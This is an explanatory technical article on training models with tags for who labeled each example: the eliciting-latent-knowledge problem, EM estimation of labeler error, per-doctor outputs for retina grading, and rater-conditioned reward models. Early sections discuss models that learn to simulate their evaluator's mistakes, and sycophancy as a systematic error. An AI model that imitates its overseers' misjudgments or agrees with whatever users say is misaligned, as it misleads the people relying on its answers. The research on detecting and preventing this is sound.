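# Training a model on who labeled each example, and choosing the labeler at test time

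## How a student is trained on labeler tags and what setting the tag does

Supervised machine learning trains a model, here called the student, on examples that come with answers, called labels. A photograph of a retina might come with a grade for disease, a sentence with a mark on every proper name, or a pair of chatbot replies with a judgment about which is better. The person, model or rule that produced a label is its labeler. Labelers are rarely equally reliable. As Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *REALM*, standard practice is to merge the labels by majority vote or simple averaging and discard the record of who gave which, so the student learns the errors of unreliable labelers.

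During training, the student receives each question with either a source tag, which identifies the labeler, or a quality tag, which gives a score or grade without naming the source. Once the student is in use, no labeler is present, so someone has to set the tag by choosing its value. That value can represent the best labeler in the data, a blend of labelers, or a labeler better than any of them.

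Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large, general body of data, usually on a smaller set of examples for one task. A weak supervisor is a labeler less capable than the student it trains. A reward model learns from preference judgments to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model.

### Learning the truth or learning the labeler

If the labels contain mistakes and the student is powerful enough to fit the pattern in them, it may learn to predict what the labeler would say, mistakes included, or it may learn to answer correctly and treat the mistakes as noise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes both possibilities. A strong student could imitate its weak supervisor, since that is what the training rewards. But pretraining may already have given the student a good internal representation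 of the task, and then the labels only have to get the student to use it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the two outcomes in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a "reporter" is trained to answer questions about the vault, using labels from people who watch the camera footage. The reporter could become a direct translator, which reports what the system's own model of the vault contains, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both give the same answers where the person is right, but where the person was wrong in the training data, only the simulator matches the label, so training favors the simulator.

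*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), proves two theorems about this. In one of its examples, a model learns to predict whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "predict correctness" and "predict the engineer's verdict" are both optimal in training, but they give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer. The first theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the model can learn, every model that performs optimally under all changes of circumstance simulates the evaluator. The second shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable models may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

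Real students are not optimal in this sense, so they can sometimes avoid copying their teachers' mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove error bounds for one such case, in which a student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. They also stress that a weaker model gives the same input the same wrong label every time, so its mistakes are not random noise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a linear student inherits only the components of its supervisors' errors that it can represent. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other accounts, which rely on a student with more capacity than its teacher, on heavier or different regularization (penalties that hold a model back from complicated fits), or on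 stopping the training early. Christiano and colleagues also say that if training favors the honest reporter when the data are perfect, it will still do so when the data contain some small rate of error.

It is unclear how well future students will avoid imitating their labelers' errors. Burns and colleagues warn that the strong models in their experiments may have lacked the features needed to imitate a small model's errors, whereas future models will probably have detailed representations of human behavior. This would make it easier for them to imitate human errors.

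Tagging has the student model each labeler under a separate tag, rather than trying to keep it from modeling them. The operator then picks a tag after training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) use this idea to target systematic errors, such as agreeing with whatever the user says, that are simple to fit and greatly lower the training loss. They train the student with a description of the evaluator beside each example, then deploy it with a description of an ideal evaluator.

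### The tagged student and the untagged student

Write x for the question, y for the label and s for the labeler. The tagged student is a model of

p(y | x, s),

the probability that labeler s gives label y to question x. Training adjusts the student to make the sum of −log p(y | x, s) over all training examples as small as possible. The same expression covers quite different systems. For a reward model, x is a pair of replies and y is the preferred one. For a language model, x is the text so far and y the next word, and for a game-playing model they are the position and the move. With a quality tag, s stands for the score instead of the name.

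An untagged student sees only x and y. With enough data and capacity it learns

p(y | x) = Σ p(s | x) · p(y | x, s), summed over all labelers s,

where p(s | x) is the share of the labels on questions like x that came from s. It learns the labelers' average, in other words, and whoever labeled most counts most. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work this out for labelers with equal shares. If the student draws its answers at random from the distribution it has learned, its expected score is the average of the labelers' expected scores, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. So this student never beats the best labeler. If it always gives its most probable answer, the result resembles a majority vote among the labelers, and a vote can beat every voter. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extend the analysis to shares that vary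 with the question, as they do when lawyers write most of what there is to read about law.

### How the tag enters the model

The most direct way to encode a labeler is an ID with a learned vector. The model keeps a table with one row of numbers per labeler, and training adjusts the rows together with everything else. In *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), each row is as wide as the network's hidden layers and is paired with a second vector, an average over the labels that the same person gave to other training examples. In *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the task is to mark names of people, places and organizations in text. The labeler's vector generates the weights of small modules inside a language model whose own weights stay fixed, so the same sentence gets a different internal representation for each crowd worker.

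A number can take the place of the ID. Ghiasvand and colleagues give labeler s a reliability β between 0 and 1 and write

p(label = y | x, s) = β · p(y | x) + (1 − β) / K,

where K is the number of possible answers and p(y | x) is the student's own prediction. At β = 1 the labeler is a perfect expert, and at β = 0 a random guesser. With four possible answers and β = 0.6, a labeler gives the right one with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, if the student is sure of it. Nobody has to supply β, because training estimates it along with the student. Strictly speaking this number is not an input to the network. It sits in a formula wrapped around the network's prediction, and its effect is fixed in advance, on the assumption that unreliable labelers err by guessing at random.

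The remaining encoding is a description in words, which Harris and colleagues put in the prompt. A similar encoding is a list of features, such as age or location. In *Learning from Imperfect Annotations*, Platanios, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020) compare ways to represent a labeler when estimating how competent that labeler is. A bare ID shares no information between similar labelers, while learned vectors in effect group them. Descriptive features would make it possible to estimate the competence of someone who labeled nothing in training. They could find no public dataset with such features, and used learned vectors.

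### Choosing a value at test time

The conservative choice is to set the tag to the best labeler in the training data. The student then answers as that labeler would have, even on questions the labeler never saw. Taking the student's most probable answer removes the labeler's occasional random mistakes, but not the consistent ones.

A combination can include every labeler. Zhang and colleagues had no expert in their crowd, so they represent one with the mean of all the labelers' vectors, reasoning that experts should endorse whatever the crowd agrees on. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) describes running the model once for each stored labeler vector, then averaging the predictions or taking the most common answer. The two methods can give different results because a network's output for the average of several vectors is generally not the average of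 its outputs for those vectors. Labelers can also be weighted unequally. *Who said what*, which studies doctors who grade eye scans, learns weights that vary by image.

Consensus can be wrong, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. In a sentence about an athlete's World Cup win, two of three crowd workers mark "World Cup" as an organization. The third agrees with the expert that it belongs under miscellaneous names, but gets the athlete's name wrong. When some expert labels exist, the same system can treat the expert as another labeler and learn a vector for the expert directly.

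The ideal-labeler setting needs a tag value that stands for someone better than anybody who labeled. The choice of encoding matters a great deal here, because a new row in a table of IDs has no learned meaning. In the usual setup, each labeler's vector starts out random and gains meaning only through training on that labeler's examples. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) compares this setup with computing the vector from a person's past labels. An ideal labeler who never labeled anything has no examples to train on and no past labels to compute from, so the vector stays random. Putting the ID into a language model's prompt does not help either. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats a prompt with an annotator's ID and no history as a measure of the model's default behavior, not the annotator's.

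When the tag is a number, such as the labeler's reliability, the student can follow a trend across its values. A student trained on reliabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has to interpolate for a setting of 0.75 and extrapolate for a setting of 1. If the system estimates reliability by itself, it also needs an assumption about which end of the scale means more reliable. Platanios and colleagues note that in their model, for a yes-or-no task, reversing every true answer and every labeler's reliability leaves the probability of the observed labels unchanged. They resolve this ambiguity by starting from a majority vote, which amounts to assuming that most labelers are right most of the time.

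Before a language model is trained on any tagged labels, it has already learned some relation between words like "unbiased" and "strongly conservative" from ordinary text. Harris and colleagues rely on that relation when they set the tag at test time to describe an evaluator who was absent from training. They also try a numerical tag that rates how easily the evaluator is swayed, and set it below every value used in training. The meaning of the words or the order of the numbers gives the student a basis for generalizing to the new tag, but doesn't guarantee that its answers will be true.

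### A worked example

In this example, yes-or-no questions are randomly assigned to two labelers, with B labeling 80% and A labeling 20%. B is always wrong on topic T, which makes up 20% of the questions. Both labelers are wrong on a separate topic S, which makes up another 5%. Their other labels are all correct. The student has enough data and capacity to learn each labeler's answers exactly.

| Topic | Share of questions | A's label | B's label | Untagged student, most probable answer | Tagged student, set to A |
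|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 20% | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| S | 5% | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| All others | 75% | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | | 95% | 75% | 75% | 95% |

On topic T, the untagged student gives B's answer a probability of 80%, because B wrote 80% of the labels. Its most probable answer is therefore wrong on all of T, and it scores 75% overall. If it sampled its answers instead, it would be right on T one time in five and score 79%, which equals the labelers' average accuracy weighted by how many labels each wrote. The tagged student uses B's labels to learn what B would say. When the operator sets the tag to A, asking for A's answers instead, the student scores 95%.

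The twenty-point gain depends on how the labelers' errors are distributed. If A had written more than half of the labels on T, the untagged student would have got T right. It would also have got T right if the questions had many possible answers and B's mistakes were scattered among them. If B's 80% were spread evenly over five wrong answers, each would get 16%, less than the 20% on A's correct answer. And if both labelers erred independently on one question in ten, whatever the topic, the untagged student would learn a 90% probability for the right answer to every question and always be correct. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single labeler who is right apart from random slips. Tags therefore add little when errors are independent and rare, but they help when particular labelers make consistent errors. Such errors are not unusual, as Abreu and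 colleagues observe that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it.

Someone also has to know that A is the better labeler, and the labels alone are not enough to determine this. Suppose the system estimates reliability from the labels, with a formula like the one in *REALM*. If the student learns B's answers on topic T, it has to treat A's labels there, 4% of all labels, as bad guesses. If it learns A's answers, it has to treat B's labels there, 16% of all labels, as bad guesses. Learning B's answers fits the data better, so the estimate would rank B above A, and setting the reliability to 1 would return B's answers. A handful of questions on T with independently checked answers would correct the ranking.

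Topic S is harder, because no label there shows the truth. A quality tag might be 0.95 on A's labels and 0.75 on B's, with 1 as the ideal setting. On T, the answer changes as the tag rises from 0.75 to 0.95, so a student that extends the trend gives A's answer, which is correct. On S, the answer is the same at both values, so there is no trend to extend. Li and Cai make the general point that, for numerical labels, adding any amount to the truth and subtracting it from every labeler's error leaves all the labels unchanged. A student that treats "ideal" as "true" would score 100% at that setting, and one that treats it as "like A" would score 95%. Both have the same training loss, because no training example carries the ideal tag.

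## Individual doctors grading eye scans

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors screen for it by grading photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). Doctors often disagree. In the data behind *Who said what*, a 2018 paper by Melody Guan, Varun Gulshan, Andrew Dai and Geoffrey Hinton, two doctors gave a photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time. A doctor who regraded a photograph later gave it the same grade only 70.7% of the time.

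A developer with labels like these can estimate the true grade of each photograph and train the student on the estimates. Guan and colleagues instead trained the student to predict each doctor's grade separately and combined the predictions afterwards. Estimating the true grades is a much older idea, and it shows how a developer can use labels to work out which labelers are reliable when nobody has the right answers.

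### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Patient records contain errors, and often nobody knows the true answer to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a way to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their model describes each labeler by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each answer the labeler might give. Write θₛ(k, j) for the probability that labeler s answers j when the truth is k, and π(k) for the share of cases where the truth is k. The likelihood, meaning the probability of all the recorded labels, is

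L = Π over cases n of [ Σ over k of π(k) · Π over labelers s of θₛ(k, yₙₛ) ],

where yₙₛ is the answer labeler s gave on case n. The inner product covers only the labelers who answered. The sum over k is there because the truth could be any of the possible answers.

The aim is to find the θ and π that maximize L. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between two steps, often starting from a majority vote. One step estimates the matrices by counting, using the current estimates of the true answers. The other uses Bayes' rule and those matrices to compute the probability of each true answer.

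Suppose doctors A, B and C each grade the same 200 scans as diseased or healthy. All three agree on 90 scans. A disagrees with the other two on 26, B on 42 and C on 42. Within each of these groups, the majority answer is "diseased" for half of the scans, so the majority vote marks 100 scans as diseased. A called 87 of those diseased, and B and C each called 79 of them diseased. The counts are the same for the 100 scans the majority marks as healthy, so the first estimates of accuracy are 0.87 for A and 0.79 for B and C.

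Now take a scan that A calls healthy and the other two call diseased. Bayes' rule compares

diseased: 0.5 × 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.0406

healthy: 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.0192

and gives a probability of disease of 0.0406 / (0.0406 + 0.0192) = 0.68. In the next count, this scan counts as 0.68 of a diseased scan and 0.32 of a healthy one. Recounting all 200 scans this way lowers A's accuracy to 0.85 and that of B and C to 0.74, and the scan's probability of disease falls to 0.59. In the seventh round it drops below one half, so the model now favors A's answer over the majority's. The accuracies eventually settle at 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B and C, with a 38% probability of disease. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure."

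The information about reliability comes from how often each pair of doctors agrees. The model assumes that errors are independent given the truth: once the true answer is fixed, one doctor's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. If A is right with probability a and B with probability b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

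In the example, A agrees with B on 66% of the scans and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 58%. These rates give three equations for the three doctors' accuracies, and the solution is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B and C, provided most doctors are right more often than wrong. If the doctors make their errors independently, only the truth can make them agree more often than chance, so a doctor who agrees more with the others must be more accurate. Two doctors would not be enough, because one agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies.

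The model also ignores how difficult each case is. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, it assumes that a labeler's answer depends on the case only through its true label, so it treats faint and obvious lesions as equally easy to spot. And if B and C tended to make the same mistakes, they would agree more often and look more reliable than they are.

Even so, a model can rank labelers well from their labels alone. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) fitted related models, which add a difficulty for each item, to six crowd-labeled datasets from outside medicine. On five of the six, the labelers' estimated abilities closely matched those from the same models fitted with the true answers.

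### One output per doctor

Guan and colleagues had 126,522 training photographs graded by 54 doctors, all ophthalmologists or trainees in their last year. Most of the doctors had graded only a small fraction of the photographs. The model was Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, with 31 output layers. Thirty of these each represented one doctor who had graded at least 1,000 photographs. The last represented the other 24 doctors together, because each had graded too few photographs to support a separate output.

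Each output gives a probability for each of the five grades. If only doctors 4 and 17 graded a photograph, training on it adjusts only their two outputs and the layers underneath. All the doctors share those layers, so each doctor's grades help the network learn which image features matter. Output s models p(y | x, s), so choosing an output has the same effect as setting a source tag. The reasoning is that predicting each doctor's grade takes more information than predicting the average, and so should teach the network more.

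To grade a new photograph, the simplest version, the Doctor Net, takes the plain average of all 31 outputs. The Weighted Doctor Net adds a second phase of training, which freezes the network and learns one weight wₛ per output. For each training photograph, the target is the average of the grades that doctors actually gave it. The prediction comes only from the outputs of the other doctors:

prediction = Σ wₛ pₛ / Σ wₛ, summed over doctors s who did not grade the photograph.

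If one doctor graded a photograph moderate and another severe, the target is half moderate and half severe. Training then shifts weight toward whichever outputs for the other doctors bring the blend closer to it. Because it leaves out the actual graders, training can set each doctor's weight using all the photographs that doctor never saw, without extra labels. Rating each doctor separately would miss that an output can also gain weight by making different mistakes from the others, which makes it more useful in a blend.

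At test time, the Weighted Doctor Net adds up all 31 outputs, using their learned weights. It therefore simulates a panel of real labelers, rather than an imagined expert, grading a photograph that most of them never saw. The weights reflect agreement with other doctors' grades, not with a known truth, because the researchers kept the specialists who set the test answers out of the training data.

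### Error rates

The test set had 3,547 photographs. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The last column is the error rate on a simpler question that clinics use for referrals, whether the disease is moderate or worse.

| How the student was trained and used | Error, five grades | Error, moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on the doctors' average | 23.83% | 9.92% |
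| One output, trained on labels re-estimated by EM | 23.74% | 10.12% |
| One output per doctor, plain average | 21.86% | 9.75% |
| One output per doctor, one learned weight each | 20.58% | 9.07% |
| One output per doctor, weights that vary by photograph | 20.63% | 9.12% |

The best version got about 730 photographs wrong, compared with about 845 for the student trained on the average. Using a separate output for each doctor lowered the error rate by 1.97 percentage points, and learning how to weight those outputs lowered it by another 1.28. Letting the weights vary by photograph didn't help, though Guan and colleagues expected it might if the doctors varied more in ability.

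The EM row is the closest comparison with Dawid and Skene's approach. It uses a 2010 algorithm by Welinder and Perona that estimates the doctors' abilities and the most likely labels, and it barely changed the five-grade error. On this dataset, keeping the doctors separate during training helped much more than estimating the correct labels beforehand. The paper calls majority voting a standard approach but gives no result for a student trained on the majority grade, so the gain over that method is unknown.

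The paper does not give the doctors' own error rates on the test photographs, so it is also unclear whether the student became better than the doctors who taught it. The paper does measure how far a student can surpass a labeler whose mistakes, unlike doctors' mistakes, are picked at random. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network trained on correct labels had a test error of 1.01%. When the researchers replaced half of the labels with random wrong digits, the error rose only to 2.29%, and with 80% wrong labels it was 8.23%. By their calculation, 60,000 labels that are right one time in five carry as much information as about 1,150 correct ones.

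*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared a related student with doctors. This student had separate outputs for two sources of grades, the screening program's graders and the researchers' own ophthalmologists, and it also had more data and sharper images. The researchers measured agreement with a panel of retina specialists using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes larger errors more. The student scored 0.84, about as well as three ophthalmologists individually (0.80 to 0.84) but below their majority vote (0.87). Part of that gap arose because the researchers deliberately set the student to catch as much disease as possible, which made it grade too high more often.

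### What the specialists' answers can miss

Guan and colleagues scored every student against grades from three retina specialists. The specialists graded each test photograph on their own, then discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

In a separate set of 1,813 photographs, Krause and colleagues found that individual specialists caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the panel finally judged moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%, and the panel identified the rest only through discussion. When a majority vote of ophthalmologists differed from the panel, the most common reason was that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Another frequent cause was dust or marks on the lens, which can look like microaneurysms.

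The panel discussed only the photographs on which its members disagreed, so if all three specialists overlooked the same lesion, their mistake remained in the reference grade. The specialists worked from flat color photographs, and Krause and colleagues note that other kinds of imaging could change the reference grades. This matters most for macular edema, a swelling in the center of the retina that doctors generally need depth information to diagnose. The error rates above concern only retinopathy.

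The boundaries between grades are also partly a matter of judgment. During their discussions, the specialists agreed on more precise definitions than they normally use in a clinic. A student can lose points for drawing a boundary in a different place than the panel did, and a student that correctly found disease the panel had missed would be marked wrong.

### Newer studies of individual medical labelers

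Recent results are mixed. *CrowdAttention* (Gil-Gonzalez, Cárdenas-Peña and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of learning from multiple labelers, including networks that learn separate parameters for each labeler. It reports F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

One of their tasks was to judge breathiness in 218 voice recordings, each rated by up to four medical experts. Modeling the labelers individually helped a lot on this task. A student model trained on the majority vote scored 42.4 and one trained on Dawid–Skene labels scored 51.0, while the networks with separate parameters for each labeler scored between 58.7 and 71.3. The experts were more reliable when grading the overall voice disorder, and on that task the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between runs.

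The result was the opposite for images of breast tissue labeled by 20 medical students and scored against senior pathologists. The majority vote scored 72.7 and Dawid–Skene labels 73.6, while the networks with separate parameters for each labeler scored 66.8 to 70.5. The images averaged fewer than 1.5 labels each, so the networks had little overlap from which to learn how the labelers differed.

The researchers' own method, CrowdAttention, did best on both tasks, with 74.6 on breathiness and 75.1 on tissue. A student trained on the pathologists' labels reached 75.6 on tissue. CrowdAttention weights each label by the probability the network currently gives that answer. Two labelers who give an image the same label therefore get the same weight, so the method doesn't use information about who gave each label.

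*Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints* (Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues, 2026) modeled individual readers of MRI scans of the joints between the spine and pelvis. Two experts had read the scans in up to three separate sessions. The student model had an output for each reader in each session, one for each reader's consistent judgments, and one for the labels on which both readers agreed every time. The researchers used this last output at test time. It is an inferred consensus that is steadier than any single reading but still based entirely on the two readers' labels.

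The student was good at telling scans with a lesion from scans without one. Its area under the curve was between 0.85 and 0.99 for each of five kinds of lesion, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the researchers scored it only on cases where the readers agreed, which are probably easier, and did not compare it with a student trained on pooled labels. The scores therefore can't show whether modeling the readers separately helped.

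Wullschleger and colleagues included a majority-vote baseline for their six non-medical datasets. Some methods that learn from individual labels had significantly better F1 scores than this baseline, but none significantly improved both F1 and calibration, which is how well a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. The method with the best F1 overall appeared poorly calibrated. The researchers did not tune the training settings for each method, and tuning can substantially change such comparisons. Poor calibration would matter in eye screening because a clinic has to choose the predicted probability of disease at which to refer a patient.

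## Reward models that are told who judged

Chatbot developers usually have no answer key either. They train a reward model on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt, then use its scores to train the chatbot, which researchers call the policy. The labelers here are the raters who make these choices, and they often disagree.

An ordinary reward model gives each reply y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

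P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scored response's chance to 88%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with all raters' choices pooled. Only the differences between scores matter, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

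Suppose 100 raters each compare A and B once, and 70 choose A. The best fit gives A a lead of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. A policy trained on these scores learns to write replies like A for everyone, including the 30 people who preferred B. But 100 raters who all prefer A would produce the same lead if inattention made each of them choose B 30% of the time, so the pooled model can't distinguish the two situations.

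### Adding the rater to the formula

A reward model with a source tag computes r(x, y, s), where s is the rater, and the formula becomes

P(A over B, for rater s) = σ(r(x, A, s) − r(x, B, s)).

How the reward model uses s determines which differences between raters it can represent. If s only adds a constant, so that a generous rater's scores are all ten points higher, the constant cancels out of every comparison. If s instead multiplies the score by β, the probability of choosing A over B becomes σ(β · [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]), where β measures the rater's reliability. When A leads by 2, a rater with β = 1 chooses A 88% of the time and a rater with β = 0.25 chooses it 62% of the time. Both still favor A, because this version treats every disagreement as error around one shared ranking.

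To fit two raters who reliably prefer opposite replies, a reward model must let the effect of a reply's content depend on the rater. One version in the survey by Liu and colleagues is r = vᵀΘφ(x, y), where φ is a list of the reply's features, v describes the rater, and the learned matrix Θ determines how much weight that rater gives each feature.

The formula also limits what setting the tag can achieve. If it multiplies a shared score by the rater's reliability, β, a more reliable rater ranks all replies the same way as a less reliable one. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from its starting point, and multiplying the reward by β has the same effect as dividing that penalty by β. Setting the tag to a more reliable rater would therefore only let the policy drift further. Knowing β is useful earlier, while the reward model is learning, because the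 choices of near-random raters then have less influence on the shared scores.

### A learned vector or a description

*You Are What You Annotate* gives each rater a learned vector, which lets the rater's effect on the prediction depend on the content. The method improved results on six of the paper's eight datasets while making the model less than 1% larger.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, measured how much of the benefit comes from knowing the individual rater. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. A model given only the text missed a person's rating by 0.90 points on average. Adding the rater's characteristics, such as gender, race and political affiliation, lowered the error to 0.81, and also adding the rater's ID lowered it to 0.61. These are ratings of single comments rather than choices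 between replies, but the prediction problem is similar.

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used preference data from Reddit summaries to learn a vector for each worker. They then grouped workers with similar preferences and trained a reward model for each group, which improved the models' win rate.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions of raters can help a model predict the ratings of people it has never encountered. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models use. Their five datasets contained 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The input was the text alone or the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race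 and education), an ID number, or both.

On new texts from raters seen in training, the attributes improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Adding attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. For raters absent from training, any gain from these additions was negligible. To find out why, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of attributes with raters who had a common one. The attributes helped mainly with the unique combinations, which the model could use as a substitute for an ID.

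Other comparisons are less clear. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which adding rater IDs to the text made predictions worse, while adding demographics improved them. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that sends each input to specialized subnetworks according to the rater's demographics. The network beat five other methods on the toxicity data, but it also has a vector for each rater, so the result doesn't show how much the demographics alone helped.

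None of the five other methods did well on all of Xu and colleagues' datasets. Jury learning was often second best but did much worse on the toxicity data, on which Gordon and colleagues had reported their large gain. One possible reason is that only 40% of raters in this comparison appeared in both training and test, so many test raters may have had vectors with little or no training.

### A scale and offset for each rater

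Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its output for each person:

predicted rating = aₛ · r(x, y) + bₛ.

The slope aₛ captures how strongly rater s reacts to a difference in quality, and the offset bₛ how generous that rater is. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so Raj blends each person's own values with the population average. The person's own value gets the weight

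ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the true variation among raters and V is the sampling noise in this person's estimate. If the noise equals the variation, the weight is one half. With four times as many ratings, V typically falls to a quarter and the weight rises to 0.8.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. A single line shared by all 1,394 raters predicted new ratings with a root-mean-square error of 25.52 points. A separate line for each rater lowered the error to 23.73, and the blended lines lowered it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the shared line's error. On a dataset of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.66%. Demographics could not replace the individual values. Of six attributes, only gender was reliably linked to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

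The accuracy of predicting which of two replies a person preferred stayed at 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order. Correcting only the offsets reduced the rating error by 7.46%, and this correction helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how generous each rater was, which doesn't help predict which of two replies that rater prefers.

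### Past judgments as the tag

A prompt can also include some of the rater's past judgments, so that the model needs examples from a new rater but no further training. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, did this with the language model Gemma 3 12B. They first trained it on more than 40 datasets with human variation or uncertainty, and then on the target dataset. A typical prompt held between 16 and 35 judgments by the same person. Their system won both tasks overall in a competition on modeling disagreement.

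The table gives their errors in predicting individual raters' judgments. For irony and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), the number is the error rate. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it measures how far the prediction was from the person's rating.

| Task | Always the most common label | Attributes and one past judgment | Many past judgments, no attributes | Many past judgments and attributes |
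|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.316 | 0.305 | 0.295 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 0.239 | 0.185 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrase | 0.362 | 0.216 | 0.122 | 0.119 |
| Entailment | 0.345 | 0.321 | 0.268 | 0.270 |

Past judgments helped on every task, but attributes gave a statistically reliable gain only on irony. The paraphrase and entailment results are less certain because those datasets had four raters and 50 test items each. The competition tested only familiar raters.

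Reward models may make poor use of examples of a person's past choices. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, swapped which reply the person had chosen in past comparisons in the prompt. The swapped examples describe someone with the opposite preferences, yet the models kept about 86% of their previously correct predictions. The models did use the examples, which raised one model's training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as the questions a person has asked before. Their alternative turns each past comparison into a small change in the model's weights, and swapping the labels reverses that change. It beat earlier methods by up to 5.85 percentage points.

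People unlike those in the training data are even harder to predict. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simplified one-layer transformer will mispredict some people however many of their choices it is given. It fails because it processes the choices in a fixed linear way. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the frequency of a choice reveals the strength of the preference, so a more flexible model could in principle recover that strength.

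Sun and colleagues add response times, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. On simulated raters from a new population, the small language model GPT-2 was right 69.4% of the time without response times and 87.5% with them. With 16 examples from people choosing between foods, accuracy on a new group rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. That dataset had only 42 participants, and neither experiment involved chatbot replies.

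### Choosing a panel

Gordon and colleagues built jury learning to let users choose whose judgment to predict. A moderator fills twelve jury seats by naming individuals or characteristics, such as six women and six men. The system draws matching people from the dataset, predicts each person's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this for 100 draws and returns the median, so a few badly modeled jurors have little influence. The jury's makeup can depend on the comment, for example with more women judging comments about women's rights.

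The researchers checked these predictions against 550 panels, each of ten people who had rated the same comment. The system's prediction of a panel's average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a standard classifier.

They then recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design panels, and could analyze 16 of the designs. The share of non-White jurors on the panels was 2.9 times their share among the dataset's raters, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times theirs. On average, the panels disagreed with the standard classifier about whether a comment was toxic for 13.6% of comments. Two random raters disagreed on those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for comments whose verdict stayed the same.

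Some of the changed decisions may reflect better prediction rather than the choice of panel, because the comparison was with a different model, not with a jury drawn in the dataset's proportions. The system matched the chosen jurors much more closely than the classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 points compared with 1.05.

### Sending questions to the most expert rater

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) choose the rater earlier, while collecting the labels. In their model, a rater's reliability β varies with the question. They simulated four raters, each an expert on a different part of a task, and had them compare short clips of a simulated machine balancing a pole or walking. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the machine's controller.

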